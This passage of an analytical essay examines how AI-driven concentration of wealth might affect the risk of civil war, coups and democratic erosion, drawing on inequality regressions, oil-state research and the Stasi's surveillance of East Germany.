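A gap between the owners of AI and everyone else is vertical inequality, which has the weakest link to civil war. In the hypothetical United States where all income comes from capital, the income Gini rises from 42 to 75. By Collier and Hoeffler's coefficient, that rise would increase the odds of civil war by 64 percent, with a margin of error from about half the present odds to five times as high. This estimate is unreliable because no country on record has had an income Gini of 75. But even a fivefold increase would start from a very small risk, since Fearon and Laitin found that the richest fifth of countries were practically immune to civil war.

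AI could weaken that immunity if it broke the link between a country's average income and the conditions that usually come with it. Until now, countries with high GDP per person have nearly always had well-funded governments and young people with too much to lose to join a rebellion. If most of the gains from AI went to a few owners, GDP per person could rise while young people's prospects got worse, and the government could also run short of money if it failed to tax the owners. A regression based on GDP would then underestimate the country's risk of rebellion. Rebels would still find it hard to hide, given modern roads, police and communications.

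The statistics link inequality more directly to coups than to civil wars, at least in developing countries, the only ones Houle studied. *Policy Change and Coups* suggests that a sudden and very large tax on AI owners could raise the risk of a coup in a country where the army already meddles in politics. Introducing the tax early, before their fortunes grow, would give the owners less reason to resist.

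The risk is greater if the gains from AI follow ethnic or regional lines. Suppose a group with a tenth of a country's people starts at the national average income of 100, and AI raises its income to 300 while everyone else stays at 100. The average rises to 120, so the group earns 2.5 times the average. With Cederman and colleagues' coefficient of 1.73, its odds of civil war roughly quadruple. The odds for the other nine-tenths rise by only 6 percent because their income is still close to the average. The most likely conflict in this example is therefore a rich region trying to secede, as Slovenia and Croatia did from Yugoslavia, rather than an uprising by the poor majority.

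This applies only where the winners or losers already think of themselves as a people and have organisations that represent them. The engineers and investors around San Francisco have grown rich from AI, but they are not an ethnic group and no party campaigns for their independence. The risk would be greater in a country whose wealthiest region already has its own language and separatist party, or in one where AI destroyed the main occupation of an already excluded minority.

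Ansell and Samuels's argument implies a different outcome in autocracies. AI entrepreneurs who grow rich under a dictator are the kind of rising group that wants protection against the state, so their wealth could become a force for democracy. This would happen only if the dictator let them grow rich independently. A government that owns the AI companies, or can confiscate them at any time, would never face such a group. In existing democracies, the owners already have secure property and the vote, so under the theory they have no reason to overturn the system.

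The gains from AI could also be divided unevenly between countries, with a few owning the leading AI companies and the others losing the export industries that AI replaces. None of these regressions tests inequality between countries. But Fearon and Laitin's estimate would apply directly if AI made a poor country poorer. Losing $1,000 of income per person in 1985 prices, roughly $3,000 today, would be associated with 41 percent higher odds of civil war each year.

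## Democracies that eroded after 1995

Since the 1990s, democratic erosion under elected presidents and prime ministers has been a greater threat to most democracies than rebels or soldiers. Viktor Orbán's party took over Hungary's courts after 2010. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro's government closed down the national congress in 2017, after the opposition won control of it. Erosion doesn't require an army or a crowd, so it could happen in countries far too rich for a civil war.

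### Identifying erosion

Rau and Stokes, in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (December 2024), compared 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020, including the many that never eroded. They identified erosion by following the political scientist Melis Laebens, who used yearly ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Five ratings describe checks on the government by other parts of the state, such as whether it obeys the high court, and seven describe checks by voters and civil society, such as whether journalists can work without harassment. A country counts as eroding if at least one rating in each set drops significantly within five years under a leader who first took office in a democracy. Laebens then removed declines that had another cause, such as a corruption crisis.

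This left 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average. The countries include Brazil, Hungary, India, Mexico, Poland, South Africa, Turkey, the United States and the Philippines, which had two spells.

Laebens required only 68 percent confidence that a rating had really fallen, where researchers usually want 95 percent. With twelve ratings, some will seem to fall by chance, so identifying erosion depends heavily on her judgement of individual cases. Rau and Stokes also ran their analysis with India, the Philippines and Senegal counted as never having eroded, to match a list by the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman. Inequality predicted erosion about as well as before.

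### What ten Gini points do to the risk

Rau and Stokes used a logit with one row for each country in each year, 1,922 rows in all. Countries were eroding in about 9 percent of them. The simplest version has a single predictor, the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits:

log odds of erosion = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

Sweden's Gini was 26.4 in 2017, which gives it a 4 percent chance of erosion in a given year. The United States, at 38.4, has an 8.4 percent chance, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the sample, has a 31 percent chance. A Gini 10 points higher roughly doubles the odds of erosion (e^0.67, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 2.7).

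These percentages are the chance that a country is in a spell of erosion in a given year. The chance that a spell begins in a given year is much smaller, because spells last nine years on average. A blog post, *Economics and/or politics?* (2025), estimated the chance of a spell beginning by dropping every year after a country's erosion had started. That left 23 beginnings in about 2,200 country-years, or roughly 1 percent a year. The post also separated countries by system of government, because a parliament can remove a prime minister more easily than a congress can remove a president.

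| System of government | Country-years at risk | Spells that began | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 1,115 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Semi-presidential (president and prime minister) | 516 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Presidential | 488 | 14 | 2.9% |
| Other | 78 | 0 | 0% |

Ten more Gini points slightly more than doubled the odds that erosion would begin, even with parliamentary and other systems separated. The separation matters because many presidential democracies are in Latin America, where incomes are very unequal, so the system of government could have accounted for the apparent effect of inequality. The post's preferred equation gives a parliamentary country as equal as Sweden about a 2 percent chance of starting to erode within ten years, and a presidential country as unequal as the United States about a 15 percent chance. Inequality had no clear effect on how soon a spell of erosion ended.

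National wealth and long experience of democracy protected countries against coups but gave them much less protection against erosion. Income per person had no visible effect until Rau and Stokes also controlled for the calendar year, and even then its effect was weaker than inequality's. The age of a democracy made no difference, whether or not the sample included the United States.

The odds of erosion rose by about 20 percent a year. Rau and Stokes interpret this as leaders copying one another, and they point to the resemblance between the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the one on Brazil's congress two years later. But the spread of social media or the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis could also have produced the same trend.

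Wealth concentration predicted democratic erosion slightly better than income inequality did, and the share of wealth held by the top 1 percent was the best predictor. The difference was too small to show that concentrated wealth is more dangerous than unequal income. The finding still matters for AI, which could raise the wealth of a few shareholders long before it changes most people's pay.

### Does inequality come first?

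Leaders who weaken the courts might also enrich their friends, in which case erosion would cause inequality. Rau and Stokes think this is unlikely to explain their result, because incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador. Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India also favoured more generous spending than rival parties of the right. The blog post deals with the problem better by using only the years up to the start of each spell, so a leader's later policies cannot have affected its Gini figures.

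Neither answer rules out a third factor that causes both inequality and erosion. A country where a small group has long controlled the land, the courts and the police may be both unequal and easy for a president to take over. In *Reply to Fiscella*, Rau and Stokes (2025) say they tried adding corruption to their models and found no robust link with erosion. They also say their findings do not fully explain the recent wave.

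Rau and Stokes removed lasting differences of this sort by giving every country its own constant, and inequality still predicted erosion. But in a logit model, a country that never eroded drops out of this test because its constant alone predicts its record perfectly. The test therefore uses at most 22 countries, and incomes in most of them changed slowly.

Several cases also fit the theory poorly. Ukraine in 2015 was more equal than 85 percent of democracies, Hungary more equal than 80 percent and Poland more equal than two-thirds, yet democracy eroded in all three. *Investing in Democracy Means Fighting Income Inequality* (Stokes 2025) suggests that in formerly communist Europe, rising inequality mattered rather than a high level of it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a country can then fit it either by being unequal or by becoming less equal.

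Evidence from US states gives some support to the idea that change matters. Schechtl (2025) combined new estimates of wealth inequality in all 50 states with an index of how democratic their institutions are. Democracy scores tended to fall in states where wealth inequality rose, and the link was strongest for the wealth shares of the top 1 percent up to the top 0.01 percent. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research institute on inequality, Schechtl stressed that this finding concerns change over the last 20 years. New York is one of the states with the most unequal wealth, but its democracy score is not bad.

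Schechtl also found that growth in Republican representation in a state legislature was associated with backsliding where wealth inequality was rising. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline was due to money and how much to a national party's strategy on voting rules and district boundaries.

### The evidence against a link

By contrast, *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (Ansell and Samuels, 2018) found that income, wealth and land inequality had no consistent effect on democratic quality. The paper covered more than 100 countries from 1960 onwards and used four ratings of democratic quality. Every equation compared each country with itself over time and used inequality measured five years before the rating.

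Ansell and Samuels's explanation extends their theory that rising elites want protection from the state. In a democracy, the rich already have that protection and can buy influence within the rules at low cost. The American financial sector spent about $2 billion on lobbying and federal campaigns in 2015–16, which was little compared with what it stood to gain. Rich people therefore have little reason to attack the system. Ansell and Samuels expected landowners in poor countries to be the most likely exception, because land cannot be moved abroad, but they found no consistent effect there either.

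The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Ansell and Samuels's main estimate is that ten more Gini points of income inequality lower a democracy's score by 0.22 on the 21-point Polity scale, with a margin of error from 0.55 lower to 0.11 higher. In Rau and Stokes's equation, ten more points raise the share of years that a country like the United States spends eroding by about seven percentage points. If erosion lowers a country's score by three Polity points, that increase would lower its average score by only 0.21, almost the same as Ansell and Samuels's estimate. The average changes little because erosion is rare, even if it becomes twice as common. In high-income countries, Ansell and Samuels did find a statistically significant negative effect of about 0.4 points for ten Gini points, but it was small, and they regard the pattern across all their tests as no more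 than chance.

The test could also have missed a real effect. Within a single country, the Gini typically varied by only 2.3 points around its average, compared with 6.6 points between countries. Countries with the top Polity score also could not score any higher.

The theory that elites break the rules because they fear taxation depends on the motives of the rich, whereas Rau and Stokes's explanation depends on voters. The rich could be content with democracy while angry voters elect someone who damages it. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela campaigned against the rich, and other leaders who eroded democracy have come from the nationalist right. This is difficult to reconcile with elite fear of taxation and easier to reconcile with popular grievance.

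Later work has not settled the dispute. *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective* (Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon, 2025) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and finds no discernible net effect of inequality on democracy. *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, a Substack post that quotes this result, criticises Rau and Stokes for using few control variables and showing only a correlation. The post's own tests, which controlled for fixed differences between countries, gave mixed results and very small effects. It found some sign that inequality is harmful only at extreme levels, where the top 1 percent received more than 15 or 20 percent of income, but this disappeared when it used inequality from earlier years to guard against reverse causation.

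The objection about correlation is right, but the post omits the test in which Rau and Stokes gave each country its own constant. Like Ansell and Samuels, it looks at average democracy ratings, which are poorly suited to detecting 23 spells of erosion. The association between inequality and these spells is probably real, but it is much less certain that reducing inequality would have prevented any of them.

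### Polarisation and distrust

Rau and Stokes think inequality erodes democracy partly through polarisation, which they define as dislike of the people who support the other party. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* (2025), an article they wrote for a trade union's magazine, describes the choice polarised voters face. Suppose a voter's leader is attacking the courts, and she values independent courts at 5. If she thinks the other party would do her harm worth 3, she votes against her leader. If she comes to think the harm would be worth 8, she puts up with the attack, even though she values the courts as much as before.

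There is now causal evidence for the first step, from inequality to polarisation. Eldes, McCarty and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Incomes and Partisan Replacement*, studied American state legislatures from the 1990s to 2022. They used a simulated instrument, which is typically the inequality a state would have had if its starting mix of incomes had followed national trends. This removes the influence of the state's own politics on its incomes. Rising inequality pushed the parties much further apart, mainly because Republicans replaced moderate Democrats. The effect grew in states that lost their limits on independent campaign spending after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, so political money seems to be part of the mechanism.

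However, they measure how far apart legislators' votes are, and voters who disagree about policy need not hate each other. The second step, from polarisation to erosion, rests on Rau and Stokes's own correlations. A model with only polarisation and the year assigns the higher risk to the eroding country in 83 percent of comparisons with a non-eroding one. Adding the Gini raises this to 88 percent, so inequality seems to matter in ways other than through polarisation. But V-Dem's experts rate both polarisation and the checks on government, and someone alarmed by a country's politics may rate it worse on both.

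The other path Rau and Stokes propose is institutional nihilism, their term for the belief that existing institutions cannot solve serious problems. People who think the economy is rigged may not care if a president attacks institutions they already consider corrupt. The evidence for this path is weaker. *Enough is enough?*, a review of the theories connecting inequality with support for democracy, describes the empirical results as mixed. The AFT article describes an experiment in Mexico in which researchers showed people the president's claim that the national election authority was corrupt, then showed some of them a rebuttal. The rebuttal improved opinions of the authority even among the president's supporters. Leaders can apparently create some of the distrust they benefit from, whatever the distribution of income.

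The choices parties offer voters also matter. Stokes points out that by 1990 Europe's left-wing parties had begun to depend more on middle-class than on working-class votes, while conservative parties still opposed social spending. Voters who had lost out from trade and deregulation had few mainstream parties to turn to. *Beyond Performance*, a reply in the Journal of Democracy, gives the economy a smaller role. It argues that democracy has survived in some weak economies and eroded in strong ones, so the explanation must include leaders' methods and the failure of institutions to restrain them.

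### Robots and votes for radical change

Studies of industrial robots are more relevant to AI because they directly test whether automation changes votes. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed, so a county with many car workers counts as highly exposed. They compared Trump's share of the two-party vote with Mitt Romney's in 2012.

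Republican support rose more in areas where exposure to robots had grown more, including within the same state and after adjusting for trade, offshoring and demographics. Local politics or a local slump might have affected how many robots firms bought, so Frey and colleagues also predicted exposure from areas' historical industries and from robot adoption in other countries, which no American county could have influenced, and the relationship remained.

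Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports their calculation that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had been 10 percent lower. If exposure had barely grown in the years before the election, she would also have won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260.

The effect did not need to be large, because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point. Moving half a percent of voters from one candidate to the other would have changed the result. A modest effect can decide a close election, and almost any other influence of similar size could also be said to have decided this one.

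Area figures cannot show whether the people who changed their vote were displaced workers or neighbours who still had jobs but worried about the town. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig instead used surveys of individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to her exposure to automation, because she may already have lost a better one to it. They therefore predicted which jobs she would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines can do those jobs and how quickly her country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their attitudes to immigration and tradition.

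The robot studies show that automation can increase the number of voters who want drastic change, but that is only one of the conditions a leader needs to erode democracy. Voting for a radical party does not itself erode democracy, since most such parties never govern and some that do govern do not interfere with the courts.

Comparable evidence for AI is scarce, and much of the research so far deals with attitudes and party positions. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), for example, examines the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments. AI may not move votes in the same direction as robots did. Robots mainly displaced factory workers without degrees, the group that swung most towards Trump. AI seems to have first affected the jobs of young office workers and programmers, many of them graduates, who may turn to the radical left, a protest party, or no party.

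### Why erosion is likelier than revolution

Several obstacles make it hard for AI-driven wealth concentration to cause a revolution in a rich democracy. The government can pay its soldiers, rebels have nowhere to hide, and angry people can vote. Rau and Stokes's results suggest that these obstacles do little to prevent democratic erosion. High income and a long democratic history offer at most weak protection, and leaders who erode democracy come to power through elections.

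Concentrated wealth could help such a leader even if its owners did not conspire. If AI made a few people much richer, they could finance campaigns and buy media companies, and support from only one or two of them could be enough to help a candidate who is hostile to the courts. Most owners might still prefer secure property and the rule of law, as Ansell and Samuels argue. But a president who controls the regulators can threaten any company, and owners may find it safer to cooperate than to resist.

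Erosion is also easier to reverse than a revolution. Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023 after eight years of weakening the courts and the press. Brazilians voted out Jair Bolsonaro, and South Africa's governing party forced out Jacob Zuma. Poor economic performance contributed to several such defeats. An AI boom that kept incomes rising might therefore protect a leader who is eroding democracy, just as it might keep people from revolting.

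The risk depends on how far inequality rises. If AI raised the American Gini after taxes and benefits by ten points, to about 48, the blog post's equation implies that the ten-year risk for such a country would double from about 15 to about 30 percent. A Gini of 48 is within the range of the data. If all American income came from capital, the Gini would be 75, and Rau and Stokes's equation gives a 52 percent chance of erosion in any year at that level. That figure is an extrapolation, because the most unequal democracy in the sample, South Africa, had a Gini of only a little over 60. South Africa's inequality also follows racial lines that apartheid drew, so it is a poor guide to a society divided between shareholders and everyone else.

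Taxes and benefits could keep a country from reaching that number even if machines earned most of the income, since Rau and Stokes measure what people have left after redistribution. This would require the government to still have reasons to redistribute. Nearly every democracy in the sample depended on its people as workers and taxpayers. Venezuela, whose government relied largely on oil revenue, was an exception. By 2020, it was also the only country in the sample whose erosion had ended in autocracy.

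## Oil states: governments that do not need their people's taxes

Oil money paid for much of what Venezuela's government did while democracy collapsed there. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government gets its income mainly from resource rents instead of taxes on its people's work. The clearest examples are the six Gulf monarchies: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. They are among the most unequal societies in the world, yet families that ruled before the discovery of oil kept all six thrones through the Arab uprisings of 2011. Several writers on AI think rich democracies could come to resemble them.

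### How unequal the Gulf is

*Measuring Inequality in the Middle East 1990-2016* (Alvaredo, Assouad and Piketty, 2018) treats the region from Egypt to Iran and from Turkey to the Gulf as one country of about 410 million people. The richest tenth received about 64 percent of all income, compared with 47 percent in the United States and 63 percent in South Africa. The Gulf states had 15 percent of the region's adults and 42 percent of its income, so the average adult there had about four times the income of the average adult elsewhere in the region. This gap has caused conflict between countries, and the paper gives Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as an extreme example.

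In the Gulf states, the richest tenth received about 54 percent of income in 2019, according to *Income Inequality in the Middle East* (Moshrif 2020). The main divide is between citizens and foreign workers, who make up almost 60 percent of the Gulf's population and about 90 percent in Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates. In those three countries, citizens report incomes about 3.5 times those of foreigners. Citizens typically pay no income tax and get free health care and schooling, and many expect a government job.

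These figures are rough. Household surveys in some Gulf states capture only 20 to 30 percent of national income, because they miss the profits of state oil companies and the earnings of state investment funds. Researchers have to guess how much of the rest to credit to citizens. Lists of billionaires leave out ruling families, whose property is hard to tell apart from the state's. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* puts the average wealth of the richest tenth in the Middle East and North Africa at 645 times that of the poorest half, not very far from the ratio of 524 in North America and Oceania.

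### Why oil might keep rulers in power

Oil usually sells for much more than it costs to pump, and the difference is rent. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's widely used definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rent, the state collects it directly, and only a few people work to produce it. Farm exports rarely fit this definition, because farming needs many workers and the money goes to the growers.

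Ross describes three ways oil could protect an autocrat. First, rulers with oil can buy support with jobs and subsidies and keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends their money. Second, rulers can pay for more police and soldiers. Third, growth that comes from oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that oil was associated with less democracy both inside and outside the Middle East, and found at least limited support for all three explanations.

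The argument about taxes comes from European history. Charles I had to call Parliament in 1640 because he needed tax revenue, which a ruler with enough oil income does not. But Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in that region had ever led to demands for accountability. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. For the Gulf, the argument about buying support is therefore stronger than the one about taxes.

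### The dispute over the evidence

Oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They looked at 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight and improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no "resource curse", the harm that natural wealth is supposed to do to a country.

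Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most years in the data are from before oil mattered. No country produced $100 of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took over the oilfields or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. If oil helps a ruler only when the ruler gets the money, its effect should appear after that change.

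The table shows the yearly chance, in percent, that a country moved to democracy. It divides countries by the yearly value of the oil they produced per person, first at $100 and then at $500.

| Period | Below $100 | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, oil made no difference to a country's chance of becoming democratic. At the later rates of transition, a country producing less than $500 of oil per person has about a 51 percent chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, compared with about 14 percent for a country producing more.

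Andersen and Ross also point out that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. Oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more. Haber and Menaldo counted the small improvement as evidence against an oil curse, but it could equally mean that oil had held the oil states back.

This reply is convincing but leaves some doubt about the size and cause of the effect. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, which gives each country its own constant, an extra $2,618 of oil per person lowers a country's democracy score by only one point out of 100 over five years. If the model dates the change in oil's effect to 1984 instead of 1980, the drop is 4.7 points. They think these models understate the effect because they include democracies, which oil may not harm. They also say they cannot prove that government takeovers of oilfields were the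 cause. Many countries without oil became democratic after 1980 because Soviet power was collapsing, not because they lacked oil. Andersen and Ross adjust for how democratic each country's region and the world were, but this removes only part of the problem.

Other evidence mostly supports them. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. He also notes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully moved to democracy between 1960 and 2008. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that fifteen years after a country's oil output peaked, its democracy score was on average about nine percentage points above trend, mainly because of countries that peaked after 1980.

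Latin America is an exception. As *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that its oil-rich countries were more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. He argues that oil lets a government spend on the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear democracy.

Oil can keep a ruler in office even when the country is not peaceful. Fearon and Laitin linked oil exports to civil war. Ross's review concludes that oil helps trigger violence in poor and middle-income countries, particularly where it lies under the land of a marginalised ethnic group.

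### Money and force in 2011

In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free staple foods for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced spending of about $130 billion, close to $7,000 per citizen and about a quarter of a year's GDP. It paid for housing, higher public-sector wages, unemployment benefits and 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. Protests in Saudi Arabia stayed small and were mostly in the Shia towns of the east.

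The spending probably helped, but the Saudi government also banned demonstrations. Senior clerics condemned them as un-Islamic, and police filled the streets on the day activists had chosen for a mass protest. Despite Kuwait's payments, protesters stormed the parliament building in November over alleged corruption, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

Bahrain had much less oil than its neighbours. Its king offered each family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, three days before protests began, but large crowds came out anyway. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia, while the royal family is Sunni. The protesters wanted political power and an end to discrimination as well as jobs and houses. In March about 1,500 Saudi and Emirati troops and police arrived, and Bahrain's security forces cleared the protesters' camp. A commission of inquiry counted 35 deaths. The case suggests that cash works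 less well against horizontal inequality, because a payment does not give an excluded group a share of power.

Libya had Africa's largest oil reserves and only about six million people. Muammar Gaddafi's government promised cash and big pay rises too, but only after its forces had fired on crowds and army units in the east had changed sides. NATO aircraft began attacking Gaddafi's forces in March, and rebels killed him in October. Without the air strikes he might have won, so Libya is poor evidence that protest alone can bring down an oil state.

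### Iran, the oil state that broke

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, nine years before the country's revolution.

Iran's oil revenue rose about fourfold in the two years after the price shock of 1973. The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, spent the money so fast that prices and rents soared, and in 1977 his government cut spending. People who had come to expect rapid improvement faced rising costs and fewer building jobs. Protests began in January 1978, organised largely through mosques and bazaars, which did not depend on the state for money. The shah had a large army and a feared secret police, but his government alternated between shooting demonstrators and making concessions.

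Then the oil workers went on strike. They numbered only in the tens of thousands in a country of about 36 million, but that autumn they cut output from nearly six million barrels a day to under two million. The shah left in January 1979, and in February the army declared itself neutral. A state that earns its money from a few workers depends heavily on them, even if it may not need most of its people. British miners had the same kind of power when they went on strike in 1912.

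The case also shows that oil income can cause instability when it changes quickly. Unlike the shah, Gulf rulers now have huge investment funds that let them keep spending when oil prices fall.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could do to all governments what oil did to these states. They say governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce income, which governments tax and companies turn into profit, and because people can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state pays for schools, courts and roads partly because they make its citizens more productive, and it would lose that return if AI did the work. They expect governments would then spend less on people and more on AI, much as some oil-rich rulers spend only what it takes to get the oil to a port.

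They think the AI version would be worse for three reasons. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, but AI might do that work. AI could also detect and suppress revolts.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends this outcome. They note that states rely on their citizens for tax revenue and to staff the security forces and legal system. If AI gradually supplies all three, the state becomes both more capable and less dependent on its people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under concentrated AI wealth as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

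### Who would own the revenue

The biggest difference between Gulf oil and AI is that governments own the oil, and AI mostly belongs to private shareholders. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that oil did little to help autocrats while foreign companies kept the profit. Most governments today are in a similar position with AI, since the leading companies are in the United States and China. A country that only buys AI from abroad would lose wage taxes without gaining any rent.

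Even a government with AI companies at home would have to tax them first. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and pay 35 percent of it in tax, while owners receive the rest and pay 20 percent. The government collects 29 percent of national income, and almost three-quarters of that comes from workers. If workers' share of income falls to 30 percent and tax rates stay the same, revenue drops to 24.5 percent. Raising the tax on owners to about 26 percent would restore revenue, but workers would then provide just over a third of it.

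A government that fails to tax the owners therefore risks running short of money, as Charles I did, while one that succeeds depends less on its people, as Gulf monarchies do. The second problem is still far off. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

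Private ownership also reverses Dunning's argument about Latin America. AI profits go to private owners, so the prospect of redistributing them would give the richest people a reason to resist democracy, unless the state owned a large stake from the start.

### Norway had votes first

Norway found its oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service and a free press. It now has an investment fund that Drago and Laine put at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly $9,000 per person, and still taxes its citizens heavily to cover the rest of its budget. An AI economy could in principle raise a similar sum. If owners of capital received 70 percent of American income, an extra 15 percent tax on that income would raise about $9,500 per person at today's GDP.

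Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Ross is more cautious in his review, because studies disagree about whether oil strengthens existing democracies, weakens them or does neither. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and the oil boom that followed helped to pay for the spending that made him popular.

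Being a democracy before the money arrives seems to help, but it is no guarantee. Norway is also an easier case than an AI economy would be. Its oil industry employs few people, but the rest of its economy still needs workers, who have strong unions and pay taxes. Norway shows that voters can control a large rent, but not whether they could still do so if nobody needed their work.

### Would the payments last?

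Two autocratic oil states with similar incomes treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each country had one autocratic ruler and slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

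Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money out of fear, when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays out of fear can stop once the fear has gone, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies. They add that a ruler with AI might never be afraid of revolt.

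Events since 2011 support them only in part. When oil prices fell, Saudi Arabia cut state employees' allowances in 2016, then restored them the next year. It introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and added monthly payments after people complained. In 2020 it tripled the tax to 15 percent and ended a cost-of-living allowance, and no mass protest followed. The government took back some of what it had given, but most of the system survived.

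Foreign workers are harder to fit into Drago and Laine's theory. They do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf, yet they get no share of the oil money, and their right to stay usually depends on an employer's sponsorship. Citizens receive far more, though the oil industry needs few of them. Economic usefulness therefore isn't enough to secure a share of a country's wealth, and citizens can get a share without it.

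Gulf citizens are still useful to their rulers because they fill the ministries, the police and much of the armed forces. Without loyal subjects, a royal family would have to rely on foreigners for protection. If AI did those jobs, rulers would have less reason to keep paying their citizens.

Some researchers therefore want governments to act early. *Position* (2026) proposes passing a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to help people. Most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, contrary to the paper's account of oil states. A token tax would also make the state more reliant on AI revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. The tax's value would depend on whether voters could still stop a later government from keeping the money.

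## East Germany in 1989: a watched society that revolted

Drago and Laine expect that a ruler with AI would have little reason to fear revolt, because AI could find opponents early and suppress them. East Germany tried to do both with human labour. The country was fairly equal, since the communist state owned nearly all large businesses and managers did not earn much more than workers. Its collapse in 1989 is therefore poor evidence about the effects of inequality, but a good test of whether a government can stay in power by watching its people.

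### What the Stasi knew

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers by 1988, according to the BStU, the agency that used to manage its files. Roughly one person in 59 worked for it, in a country of about 16.4 million. The Stasi opened letters, eavesdropped on critics and broke into flats. By the late 1970s it also relied on what it called *Zersetzung* (decomposition), ruining critics' reputations and friendships with rumours and anonymous letters. The Stasi Records Archive still holds 111 kilometres of documents, although officers destroyed many in the Stasi's last months.

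In a secret report from 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with 2,500 members, or one East German in 6,500 (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, in translation at German History in Documents and Images). About 600 people led the groups, and some 60 formed a "hard core", many of whom the Stasi named. It admitted that it had not reduced the number of groups, because new ones formed as fast as old ones broke up. It blamed the opposition largely on Western governments, diplomats and journalists.

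According to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked one of his generals at a meeting in late August 1989 whether 17 June might break out tomorrow. He was referring to the revolt that peaked on 17 June 1953, in which 500,000 people took part before Soviet tanks helped to crush it. After that revolt, the party leadership told the Stasi to send it regular secret reports on the state of the country.

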